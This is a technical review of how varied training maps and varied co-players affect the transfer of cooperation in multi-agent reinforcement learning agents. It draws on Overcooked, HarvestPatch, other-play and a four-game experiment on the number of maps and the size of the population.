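# Varied maps, varied co-players and the transfer of cooperation in reinforcement learning agents

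## Cooperation, transfer and diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in a simulated world, receives a number after each action, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into the same world, so each one's results depend on what the others do. Agents can learn to cooperate this way, for example by cooking a meal together, passing each other in a corridor, or leaving enough of a common resource for it to grow back. The cooperation often breaks down when the corridor changes shape, or when the other agent comes from a different training run.

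Researchers have tried to prevent this by training agents on many maps, with many different co-players, or occasionally both. The subject here is whether any of these methods produces cooperation that carries over to new settings.

### Policies, rewards and returns

An agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent has observed so far. The policy changes during training and normally stays fixed during testing.

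The usual model of a shared world is the Markov game. At each time step the world is in some state, and every player observes all or part of it. The players act at the same moment. Their joint action and the current state determine, with some element of chance, the next state and each player's reward. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, use this model for four different games. Their agents learn to maximise a discounted sum of future rewards, the return:

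$$R_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward of player $i$ at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the randomness in the game and the policies. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. McKee and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now.

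Test results are usually given as each player's plain total reward over an episode (one full play of the game). The collective return is the sum of these totals over all players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) instead reports the per-capita return, which is the collective return divided by the number of players. Both measures rank groups of equal size in the same order.

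### Shared rewards, rivalry and social dilemmas

In a shared-reward game, all players receive the same reward, so nobody can gain at a partner's expense. In a purely competitive game, such as Go, one side's gain is the other's loss. A social dilemma lies between the two. Each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if all act selfishly than if all cooperate.

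The shared-reward game that recurs most often in this literature is Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the research version from a commercial video game. Two cooks move around a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery pays both cooks 20 points. A cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever it faces. Some later versions use tomatoes, with the same rules otherwise. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, most of them to make a particular kind of coordination hard:

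- Cramped Room is a small kitchen with one pot, where the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate area. One lies closer to the onions and the other closer to the serving counter, so it pays to specialise.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, and the cooks have to move round it in compatible directions.
- Forced Coordination splits the ingredients and equipment between two sides, so neither cook can serve a soup alone.
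- Counter Circuit is a larger loop in which the efficient method, not an obvious one, is to pass onions across the middle counter.

These five are still in use. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) evaluates its agent on exactly this set.

HarvestPatch is the recurring social dilemma. In the version McKee and colleagues use, six players move around a 35-by-35 grid where apples grow in separate patches, and each apple is worth one point to the player who picks it. The chance that a picked apple grows back is 0.025 per step if three or more apples remain in its patch, 0.005 if two remain and 0.001 if one remains. The average wait is 40 steps at the highest rate and 1,000 steps, the length of an episode, at the lowest. An empty patch never recovers, so a player who takes the last apple gains one point while all six lose everything the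 patch would have produced. Players can also tag others with a short beam that removes anyone it hits for 50 steps. Tagging carries no reward or penalty of its own, but it reduces competition for apples.

### Self-play, cross-play and conventions

The simplest way to train an agent for a multi-player game is self-play, in which the agent plays only with copies of itself. This worked very well in Go, but Carroll and colleagues use two tiny games to explain why the success need not extend to cooperation. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst its opponent can do and counts on 3 points, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In the shared-reward game, the agent expects its partner to make the best choice and counts on 8 points, but the partner blunders and both get 1. Unlike an opponent's mistakes, which help the agent, a partner's mistakes hurt the whole team, especially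 if the agent never encountered such mistakes in training.

Two partners can fail together even when both are competent. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten identical levers. Two players each pick a lever without communicating, and they score 1 point only if their picks match. Agents that train together settle on one lever and score 1.0 every time. Agents from separate training runs have usually settled on different levers, so they average about 0.1. The choice of lever is a convention, an arbitrary but workable way to divide a task or match actions. Another convention is the direction in which players circle the Coordination Ring kitchen.

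Hu and colleagues then reduce the reward for one lever to 0.9. Self-play still settles on a 1-point lever, which scores higher in training. With an outside partner, however, choosing among the nine identical 1-point levers scores about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that two designers working separately could both single out from the rules of the game. A policy that suits unfamiliar partners may therefore score slightly lower with its own training partner.

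Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that self-play in a competitive game keeps generating new experience, because each player finds and exploits the other's weaknesses. In a cooperative game, once two agents have found an arrangement that works, neither gains by departing from it alone, so they stop exploring and nothing in self-play corrects a bad convention.

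Researchers test whether agents rely on private conventions through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a new partner at the first meeting, with no further training. To measure it, researchers train the same algorithm several times from different random seeds (the numbers that fix its chance elements) and record the score of every pairing in a square table. The self-play score is the average of the diagonal, where agents play with their own training partners, and the cross-play score is the average of the remaining entries. A large gap between the two means that the agents rely on conventions that agents from other runs don't share.

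All the agents in such a table come from the same code, whereas partners in the real world would come from different builders. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested how much that matters. They varied the programming details of one algorithm to get 22 versions, trained each from eight seeds, and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Pairs from the same version averaged 4.89 points and pairs from different versions 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. For that algorithm, in the one game they tried, pairing agents from different seeds of the same version was a fair substitute for pairing agents from different versions. The result is not evidence about partners that learned by another method, let alone about people.

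### Overfitting to a map and to co-players

An agent overfits when it learns details specific to its training situation instead of the task. Overfitting to a map is well known in single-agent research. The agent memorises which action to take at each position, and those actions no longer work when the walls move. The standard measure is the generalization gap, the difference in performance between training maps and held-out maps, which the agent never trained on. To get enough maps, researchers use procedural generation, in which an algorithm builds each map from random choices.

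The early quantitative case for overfitting to co-players comes from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their main test was a two-player game of laser tag on a grid, with each agent seeing only part of the map. Hitting the other player twice with a beam earned a point and sent that player elsewhere. The two agents learned side by side, each treating the other as part of the scenery. Lanctot and colleagues repeated the training with nothing changed except the random seed, built the table of pairings, and computed the proportional loss

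$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average on the diagonal and $\bar{O}$ the average off it. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44 points between them and mixed pairs 20.03, a loss of 34.2 per cent. On two larger maps, where each agent saw a smaller share of the whole, the losses were 62.5 and 71.7 per cent. In every case the mixed pairs had trained on that very map, under identical rules.

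The size of the effect depends on the game. The loss was 0.3 per cent in an apple-gathering game without tagging and 2.2 per cent in a game where both agents had to reach their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these games required no real coordination, so each policy worked regardless of the other. Laser tag is also partly competitive, so its losses are stronger evidence that agents depend on a particular co-player than that they fail to cooperate.

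Training with more varied co-players removed most of the loss. Lanctot and colleagues trained a hierarchy of policies, each against a weighted mixture of other policies instead of a single co-player. The losses fell to 5.5, 8.2 and 15.0 per cent. On the middle map, the score of a mixed pair rose from 9.06 to 23.45.

In practice the two kinds of overfitting are hard to separate, because an unfamiliar partner does things, such as leaving a dish on the wrong counter, that lead to states the agent never met in training. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding to training the kinds of state that an unknown partner might bring about. They conclude that failures with new partners in Overcooked come largely from unfamiliar states and much less from clashing conventions, and that the original game is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination. This seriously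 qualifies the evidence on partner diversity, much of which comes from that game.

### Transfer as a grid

Since an agent can meet a new map, a new co-player or both, tests of transfer fall into four cells.

| | Co-players from the agent's own training | Co-players from outside it |
|---|---|---|
| **Training map** | The ordinary training score | Cross-play on the training map, as in Lanctot and colleagues; new co-players in a known world, as in Leibo and colleagues |
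| **Held-out map** | The generalization gap, as in McKee and colleagues | Cross-play on held-out maps, as in McKee and colleagues and Jha and colleagues |

Each study tests only some combinations of training variation and test setting, and success in one does not imply success in another. The combinations can differ even between experiments in the same paper. McKee and colleagues measured the effect of training on varied maps using both the training maps and held-out ones. When they varied population size, they trained and tested every population on the same map, which leaves open whether a larger population helps on a new map.

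Jha and colleagues give a simple example of training that helps agents cooperate with new partners but not on new layouts. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and score when they stand on different goal cells. Self-play yields a fixed convention, perhaps that red goes up and blue goes down, which fails with a partner from another run. Agents trained with a pool of varied partners did better with new partners on the original grid, but they failed when the goals and starting positions moved.

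The same test can also belong in different cells for different agents. Jha and colleagues kept that original grid out of the training of their many-map agents, but the rival agents had trained on it. Maps and partners can also be more or less new. A partner trained from another random seed differs less from the training partners than a person or a partner trained with another algorithm does. Likewise, a new map from the training generator is a smaller change than one from a different designer.

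### Four things that "diversity" means

Environment diversity is variation in the maps or tasks an agent encounters in training, and population diversity is variation in the policies of its co-players. Experimenters need to measure both, and the measures they choose capture different things.

Environment diversity is usually measured by counting distinct maps. McKee and colleagues, who vary the number of maps from one to 10,000, acknowledge that maps may be unique in ways that make no difference to the agents. For example, agents may learn little more from a thousand kitchens that all reward the same routine than from ten.

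A population with more agents does not necessarily have more ways of playing, though the number of agents is the easiest measure of its diversity. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, observe that when agents learn together in a game with a shared reward, the reward pushes them towards the same style, and the population ends up much like a single agent in self-play. They instead trained partners separately, so that each could develop its own conventions, and kept copies from earlier in training to represent less skilled players.

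Behavioural diversity is distinct from population size. McKee and colleagues measure it directly, as the probability that two agents from the population choose different actions in the same state. Even this measure can be misleading, because different actions sometimes lead to the same outcome.

Agents in a population can also differ in their motives. An experimenter can add an incentive to each agent's own reward for keeping a particular division of reward within the group, and this target division can be the same for every agent or different for each. Such differences matter most in social dilemmas, where agents' interests conflict over who gets what. In a shared-reward game, all agents receive the same reward, so partners differ mainly in skill and convention.

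### Competence and cooperation

In a shared-reward game, nobody can profit from exploiting a partner, but a high score doesn't always reflect good coordination, because a fast cook can make up for a partner who contributes nothing. Carroll and colleagues raise the same doubt about famous results in which people and AI systems played well together in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. They suggest that the advantage may have come from the system's individual ability rather than from coordination. The Forced Coordination layout is useful for this reason, since neither player can serve a soup alone.

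Results in social dilemmas are harder to interpret, as a cross-play experiment in HarvestPatch shows. McKee and colleagues placed one agent from one population among five from another and recorded the single agent's reward. That reward was highest when the single agent had trained on one map and the other five on 10,000, and lowest when the roles were reversed. The pattern was the same on the training map and on held-out maps.

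This result more plausibly arose because the many-map groups left more apples uneaten, which the newcomer then ate, than because training on a single map makes a more skilled agent. The one-map agents may also have used the tagging beam more readily. The reward of one player out of six is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but the collective return and a record of how many patches were stripped bare would help.

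The collective return is also an incomplete measure of cooperation. A group may score badly because its members are greedy or because they are too clumsy to find the apples, and a clumsy agent that leaves a patch alone looks just like a restrained one. A group that scores well may still contain one player who benefits at the others' expense. Leibo and colleagues therefore propose measuring both the average return of the agents under test and, separately, the return of the players around them, which would fall if the tested agents did well at their expense.

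## Formal arguments for varied training, and where they stop

Researchers have two main reasons to expect that varied training helps an agent cooperate in new settings. Training with different partners may give the agent practice with the convention a stranger will use. Training on different maps may make habits that fit only one layout useless, so the agent has to learn something more general. The limits of both arguments follow from simple probability, and both weaken when the players' interests conflict.

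### Covering the conventions

Suppose that two cooks work in a narrow loop, and that every self-play run settles on clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability. Two agents from separate runs then match half the time. Now train a new agent with a pool of $m$ partners, each from a run of its own. The pool lacks one of the conventions only if all $m$ partners happened to settle on the other, and this has probability $2 \times (1/2)^m$. The pool therefore contains both conventions with probability

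$$1 - 2^{1-m}$$

This is 0.5 for two partners, 0.875 for four and 0.992 for eight, so a small pool is enough.

Covering ten equally likely conventions, as in the ten-lever game, takes a much larger pool of partners. Once the pool contains $k$ conventions, the next partner adds a new one with probability $(10-k)/10$, so finding a new one takes $10/(10-k)$ partners on average. Summing this from $k=0$ to $k=9$ gives about 29 partners to cover all ten. A pool of eight partners contains 5.7 of the ten conventions on average.

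These figures are optimistic because they assume that all conventions are equally likely and that the partners are independent. A convention that turns up in one run out of ten is missing from 43 per cent of pools of eight. If the partners learn together and drift towards one style, as Strouse and colleagues observed, eight agents may be little more useful than one. A person may also follow a convention that no self-play run produces, in which case adding more self-play partners doesn't help.

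Counting conventions can overstate the task, because one reply may suit many partners. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) formalizes this with the coverage set, which contains at least one best response to every policy a teammate could have. A minimum coverage set is one that stops being a coverage set if any member is removed. One reply might be enough for a hundred cooks who all circle clockwise at slightly different speeds, but each of the ten levers requires its own.

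### Recognising the partner

An agent that has practised every reply still has to work out which one to use. In the ten-lever game, an agent trained with ten partners, one for each lever, must choose before it has seen its new partner do anything, so it still scores 0.1 on average. If the game lasted several rounds, the agent could see which lever its partner pulled and pull the same one.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) studies a game where recognition is possible but takes effort. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions. Bob sees the action and guesses the number, gaining 1 point if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong. Either player can pass for 0 points. Bob learns the true number after each round. There are 24 possible codes that pair each number with a different action.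 If all 24 were equally likely, Bob would need about 91 partners on average to meet every one.

If Bob ignores what earlier rounds revealed, his guesses are right one time in four and lose him half a point on average, so he should always pass. If he remembers, each revealed number gives him another entry in Alice's code. Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob on pools of increasing size and tested him with Alices from outside the pool. With a small pool, he did about as well as a system that inferred Alice's intentions and then chose from a set of specialist Bobs. As the pool grew, he fell behind that system. Ni and colleagues attribute this to him settling on a fixed policy that was tolerable with everyone, because such a policy is easier to learn than an adaptive one. A larger pool thus covers more Alices but makes learning harder. The result comes from a toy game and one training method,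 though, and a Bob with a good enough memory could in principle learn any code.

Another approach is to stop conventions from forming, so that there is nothing to recognise. This is the idea of other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced with the lever game. It trains a policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where $J$ is the team's return, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the rules of the game unchanged, such as swapping two identical levers or reflecting a symmetrical room. The agent plays with a copy of itself that sees the game under a random relabelling. If the copy sees a mirror image, its "clockwise" is the agent's anticlockwise, and a private rule about direction fails during training. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses other-play,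 another who knows only the unlabelled game can do no better than to use it as well.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) qualifies this with a two-stage version of the lever game. Two different policies are both optimal for other-play in this game, but they score worse when paired with each other than when each is paired with itself. Two designers can therefore both apply other-play correctly and still produce incompatible agents.

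Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) describe a more basic difficulty in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players must choose the same card out of five, and each sees the positions and colours scrambled differently. Other-play prevents habits such as "always take green" but leaves no reason to prefer any card, so strangers choosing at random match one time in five. They therefore let each agent see, for seven steps before the choice, which part of the scene its partner's network was weighting most heavily. Of the methods they compared, this one scored highest when agents from separate runs were paired. In a game like this, strangers need a cue that arises during play as well as training that prevents such habits.

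### Changing the map every episode

The argument for varied maps leaves the partner alone and changes the kitchen. Jha and colleagues train a policy $\pi$ in self-play to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[S(\pi, \pi, m)\right]$$

where $S$ is the score of two copies on map $m$, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the distribution from which the generator draws a new map for each episode. Suppose that the pot can stand in any of $K$ places with equal probability. A habit that works for only one place pays off in one episode out of $K$, and with billions of possible kitchens an agent gains almost nothing from memorising cells. On a single map, an agent can do well by walking to the third cell from the left and interacting with whatever is there. On changing maps it does better by looking for the pot, and by noticing where the other cook is. Jha and colleagues expected the skills that survive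 this process to suit strangers as well, and their small Dual Destination game bore them out.

The argument mainly assumes that conventions depend on the particulars of the map. The rule "always go clockwise" doesn't refer to any particular cell, so it works in every kitchen that has a loop, as does "always go anticlockwise". In kitchens where both directions are equally good, the two rules earn the same score, so training gives no reason to prefer either, and agents from separate runs still match only half the time. Reflecting some of the kitchens at random doesn't change this, because both players see the same reflected kitchen and both still go clockwise. In other-play, only one of the two players sees the reflection.

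Varied maps help when one direction around the kitchen is shorter, because any competent agent that reads the map will choose it. Let $t$ be the share of maps on which the two directions are equally good, and suppose each training run is equally likely to choose either direction on such a map. Two agents from separate runs are then expected to agree on a share $1 - t/2$ of the maps, which is 90 per cent if a fifth of the maps are ties and 50 per cent if all of them are. Generating more maps from the same distribution doesn't change $t$.

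Agents trained by self-play on varied maps still form conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which two agents score by standing on the same one of two randomly placed goals. Self-play agents trained on many placements coped with new placements when paired with their training partner, but did worse with a new partner. With both a new partner and new placements, they scored about half as much as agents trained on varied maps with varied partners. Arbitrary tie-breaking between the two goals would be expected to halve the score, but other failures could produce the same figure.

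Zhang and colleagues also placed a population of self-play agents trained on generated kitchens in Coordination Ring, a kitchen excluded from their training. When holding an onion in the bottom left corner and facing up, some agents moved up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others moved right, which starts an anticlockwise one. This is a single situation chosen as an illustration, but it shows the kind of convention that the map argument can't rule out.

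Self-play on many maps also gives the agent less reason to watch its partner than the argument suggests. Because the partner is a copy, an agent that can read the map can largely predict what its partner will do, apart from randomness in the partner's actions. It can't predict a stranger this way, so it makes sense to draw both the map and the partner at random, as Zhang and colleagues do, or to pick the combinations on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, as some open-ended training methods do.

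### Why a varied pool can teach defection

The arguments so far assume that the players share a reward. In a social dilemma their interests conflict, and varying the maps does not by itself remove that conflict. If a selfish choice gives a player more reward on every map, whatever the others do, it also gives more on average over any mixture of maps. Varied maps can affect cooperation only if they change the incentives, for instance by making it easier to see and punish a player who takes too much.

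Varied partners can change the incentives, but in either direction. The prisoner's dilemma shows this with little arithmetic. Two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Let them play ten rounds, and let the learner's co-players come from a fixed pool with three types:

- a share $q$ play tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move;
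- a share $a$ always cooperate;
- a share $b$ always defect.

The learner's total over ten rounds depends on its own strategy and the co-player's type. The last row shows a strategy, explained below, that tests the co-player.

| Learner's strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 50 | 10 |
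| Test, then respond | 31 | 48 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat earns $30q + 30a + 9b$ on average, and always defecting earns $14q + 50a + 10b$. Tit-for-tat therefore does better only if

$$16q > 20a + b$$

In a pool with shares $(q, a, b) = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$, tit-for-tat earns 24.75 and always defecting earns 22, so the pool rewards reciprocity. If the first two shares are swapped to give $(0.25, 0.5, 0.25)$, tit-for-tat still earns 24.75, but always defecting earns 31. Both pools contain the same three types and have an entropy of 1.5 bits, where entropy is a standard measure of how evenly a population is spread over its types. An experimenter who reported only diversity would therefore describe the two pools identically.

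A longer game doesn't solve the problem with the second pool. Over $n$ rounds the condition becomes $(2n-4)q > 2na + b$. For large $n$ this approaches $q > a$, so reciprocal players must outnumber the unconditional cooperators however long the players interact. Adding more unconditional cooperators makes defection more attractive.

The comparison so far allows only two fixed strategies, and a learner that can tell the co-player types apart does better than both. It could start by defecting. If the co-player also defects in round one, it must be an unconditional defector, and the learner keeps defecting. Otherwise the learner cooperates in round two. If the co-player defects in that round, it is playing tit-for-tat, and the learner cooperates through round nine and defects in round ten. If the co-player cooperates again, the learner defects for the remaining eight rounds. This strategy earns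 30 points on average in the first pool and 34.25 in the second. The unconditional cooperator gets 3 points in ten rounds against it.

In a shared-reward game, varied partners should teach an agent to recognise its partner. Here, the same skill makes the agent better at exploiting others. Trained agents do acquire this skill. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained against random fixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma moved to the best response within an episode, although the outcome can differ when the pool also contains other learners. The calculation above covers only co-players that never change. Co-players that learn may stop cooperating with an agent that exploits them, which would change the pool.

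### Varied teams are a different question

There is also a theory of when diversity pays, but it concerns diversity inside one team. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, consider $N$ agents that divide their effort over $M$ tasks. Agent $i$ puts effort $r_{ij}$ into task $j$, and its efforts add up to 1. An inner function $T_j$ turns everyone's effort on task $j$ into a score for that task, and an outer function $U$ combines the task scores into one reward for the whole team:

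$$R = U(T_1, \ldots, T_M)$$

The heterogeneity gain $\Delta R$ is the best reward the team can get when its members may divide their effort differently from one another, minus the best it can get when they must all divide it the same way.

The gain depends on how each function responds to inequality. A function is Schur-convex if its value never falls when the same total becomes concentrated in fewer entries, and Schur-concave if its value never rises. Amir and colleagues prove that the gain is zero if the inner functions are Schur-concave, because replacing every agent's effort on a task with the team's average can't lower any task's score. If the inner functions are strictly Schur-convex and the reward rises with every task score, the gain is positive, unless the best uniform team already puts all its effort into a single task. For the outer function the effect reverses. When the task scores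 always add up to the same total, a strictly Schur-convex outer function makes it best to put everything into one task, which identical agents can do just as well as varied ones.

For example, suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. Each task's score is the larger of the two efforts put into it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two task scores. If each agent specialises in a different task, the reward is 1. If the agents behave identically, the most they can get is 0.5, by splitting their effort evenly. If a task's score is instead the smaller of the two efforts, both agents have to contribute to it, and specialising gains nothing.

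Amir and colleagues then trained agents under these reward rules. In a one-step game with four agents and four tasks, the learned gains matched the predicted ones. The theory also predicted the sign of the gain correctly in a football drill, although the rule made up only part of the reward there. When the larger effort counted for each task and the worse-covered task set the reward, agents with separate networks beat agents sharing one network by 1.76, with a standard deviation of 0.72. When both steps used averages instead, the difference was 0.01. In another game, the gain shrank when agents with a shared network could sense one another, because they could then head for different goals. A team can thus divide its labour without varied policies. The theory deals only with the reward, and how a world's physics affects the gain remains an open question.

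None of this shows whether varied training transfers, because a team can be varied without varied training, and the reverse. Two specialist cooks may have trained only with each other, while an agent trained with a thousand partners on a thousand maps can be deployed as a team of identical copies. The gain from specialists also depends on the team having already agreed on who does what. In the one-step game, suppose that four agents each choose one of four tasks, that one agent is enough for a task, and that the team earns nothing unless all four are covered. Specialists who trained together succeed every time, but four strangers who each choose at random succeed with probability $4!/4^4$, or about 9 per cent. A reward that favours specialists therefore also makes the team depend on a convention for dividing the tasks.

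## The four-game experiment on number of maps and size of population

The formal arguments don't show how many maps or partners an agent needs, or whether variety helps in games larger than the ten-lever game. McKee and colleagues tested both factors in four games with a single learning algorithm. They first varied the number of training maps, with every agent training in self-play, and then varied the number of agents in a population, with every population training on one map.

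### The games and the training runs

HarvestPatch and Overcooked follow the rules already described, except that in Overcooked the cooks use tomatoes, see only the seven-by-seven block of cells around them, and earn an extra point for each tomato they put in a pot. The extra point gives beginners a reward to learn from before their first delivery.

Traffic Navigation has eight players on a grid between 10 and 20 cells wide. Each player heads for a goal cell on the edge, earns 1 point on arrival and then receives a new goal. A player in a collision loses 1 point, whoever caused it. Walls create narrow passages where players have to give way to each other.

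In Capture the Flag, two teams of two search a maze of rooms and corridors for the other team's flag and carry it back to their own base. Three hits from a beam remove an opponent for 20 steps. A capture earns 6 points for the player who makes it and 5 for the teammate. Players get smaller rewards for tagging opponents and for picking up or returning a flag.

An algorithm generates the maps for each game. A HarvestPatch map has between one and 14 apple patches, so some maps offer far more reward than others. Overcooked kitchens are four to nine cells on each side and have one to three of each piece of equipment. The algorithm keeps a kitchen only if both players can make and deliver soup in it.

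For the experiment on maps, McKee and colleagues built training sets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 maps, each contained in the next larger one. They ran the training ten times for each set size (nine times in Capture the Flag) and tested every agent on 100 held-out maps from the same generator. Training ranged from 500 million steps in Traffic Navigation to 3 billion in Overcooked and Capture the Flag. The number of steps did not depend on the number of maps, so additional maps made an agent's experience more varied without making its training longer.

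### How the generalization gap closed

The table gives the average reward per agent on training maps, followed by the average on held-out maps.

| Training maps | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152.4 / 96.9 | 65.5 / 6.3 | 359.7 / 0.4 | 213.6 / 3.0 |
| 10 | 115.1 / 101.0 | 58.7 / 28.4 | 345.5 / 2.8 | 222.1 / 45.0 |
| 100 | 113.5 / 110.0 | 59.8 / 51.4 | 351.8 / 103.0 | 174.4 / 128.8 |
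| 1,000 | 114.1 / 109.8 | 58.7 / 58.5 | 296.6 / 244.6 | 159.0 / 147.7 |
| 10,000 | 114.6 / 112.5 | 59.0 / 58.9 | 284.4 / 274.0 | 161.7 / 150.5 |

Overfitting to a single map was severe in three of the games. Overcooked agents trained on one map earned a reward of 359.7 on that map but averaged 0.4 on new ones. McKee and colleagues conclude that the generalization gap approaches zero at around 1,000 maps. This is true of Traffic Navigation, where the gap at 1,000 maps was 0.2, and roughly true of HarvestPatch, where it was 4.3. In Overcooked, the gap was still 52.0, about a sixth of the training reward, and it fell to 10.4 only at 10,000 maps.

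McKee and colleagues tested the effect with an analysis of variance. Its F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation among runs in the same condition, and would be near 1 if the conditions had no effect. The numbers in brackets below depend on the number of conditions and runs, and the p-values are corrected for testing four games.

| Game | Effect of number of maps on the gap | p-value |
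|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | F(4,45) = 4.8 | 0.0025 |
| Traffic Navigation | F(4,45) = 314.9 | 1.1 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Overcooked | F(4,45) = 106.8 | 6.9 × 10⁻²² |
| Capture the Flag | F(4,40) = 12.8 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The gap between training and held-out rewards can close because agents get better on new maps or because they get worse on familiar ones. In Traffic Navigation, nearly all of the change was improvement on new maps. In HarvestPatch, the held-out reward rose by 15.6 points while the training reward fell by 37.8. Part of that fall may be due to chance. Each of the ten single-map runs used its own map, and those maps may have been richer than usual. Rewards varied widely between the runs (a standard deviation of 75), so their average has a standard error of about 24. The held-out rewards are a better guide because they come from 100 maps, and they rose by 16 per cent.

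In Overcooked, training reward fell by about a fifth, from 351.8 with 100 maps to 284.4 with 10,000. Chance in which maps were selected probably doesn't explain the drop, because it matters much less when each run uses at least 100 maps. Agents that had to learn 10,000 maps did worse on their training maps than agents that could specialise in 100.

### Mixing agents from different training sets

McKee and colleagues also grouped agents that had trained on different numbers of maps, and tested them both on a map that all of them had trained on and on held-out maps. In Traffic Navigation, every combination did equally well on the training map. On held-out maps, an agent's reward rose with the number of maps it had trained on and with the number its seven co-players had trained on. This makes sense because one lost player can block a corridor for everybody.

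The same held for new kitchens in Overcooked, where a cook benefited from both its own varied training and its partner's. Results in the training kitchen were less consistent. Agents trained on 100 or 1,000 maps scored best, and scores generally fell when only one cook had trained on a single map, but two single-map cooks did fairly well together. The runs were matched by training map, which suggests that these two cooks were copies of the same agent, so their success may just be ordinary self-play.

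Capture the Flag needed a different measure. McKee and colleagues played 100 matches between every pair of populations and calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A side with rating $r_i$ has an expected score against a side with rating $r_j$ of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. All populations started at 1,000, and the ratings moved up or down after each result until they settled.

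| Training maps | Elo on the training map | Elo on held-out maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1245 | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 1142 | 1349 |
| 10,000 | 1124 | 1369 |

On held-out maps, the rating rose with each increase in the number of training maps, though the last step, from 1,000 to 10,000, added only 20 points. On the training map, the rating peaked at 100 maps. The 100-map agents were 121 points ahead of the 10,000-map agents there, but 121 points behind them on held-out maps. With a gap of that size, the higher-rated agents would score about two thirds of the points.

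The agents trained on one map were the weakest on that map. McKee and colleagues suggest a reason when they discuss how much the single-map runs varied. An agent may struggle to learn to navigate at all on one large map with few rewards, whereas a set of maps includes some easier ones to start on. Yet in self-play on their training map, the single-map agents earned 213.6 points each, more than the 161.7 earned by the agents with 10,000 maps. The points system probably explains this, because two teams that defend badly can each capture many flags. Self-play reward is therefore a poor measure of skill in this game, and the ratings deserve more weight than the rewards in the earlier table.

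### The HarvestPatch result and its possible causes

The HarvestPatch pairings, where a one-map agent did best among 10,000-map agents and the reverse pairing did worst, are harder to interpret.

The regrowth rules determine how much a restrained group leaves for a newcomer. In a patch with room for 13 apples, a player who takes them all gets 13 points, and no more apples grow there. If the players always leave three apples, each of the ten empty places regrows with probability 0.025 per step, which gives one new apple every four steps, or up to 250 over the episode. A newcomer can take these apples as well as the last three.

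The many-map agents may have learned such restraint, or they may just have been slow. In Harvest, a closely related game, *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) reports that selfish agents deplete the apples earlier as they become more efficient, and the collective return falls. A group of slow pickers would keep its patches alive without any restraint, and a faster newcomer would do very well among them.

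Tagging is another possible explanation. In *Gossip Agents* (2026), agents in Harvest first wipe out the apples and later learn to remove rivals with the tagging beam, so that the few who remain can live off the regrowth. Many-map agents in HarvestPatch may leave apples uneaten because they often tag one another and tagged agents are absent. One-map agents may do well because they are quicker to fire and so remove their rivals.

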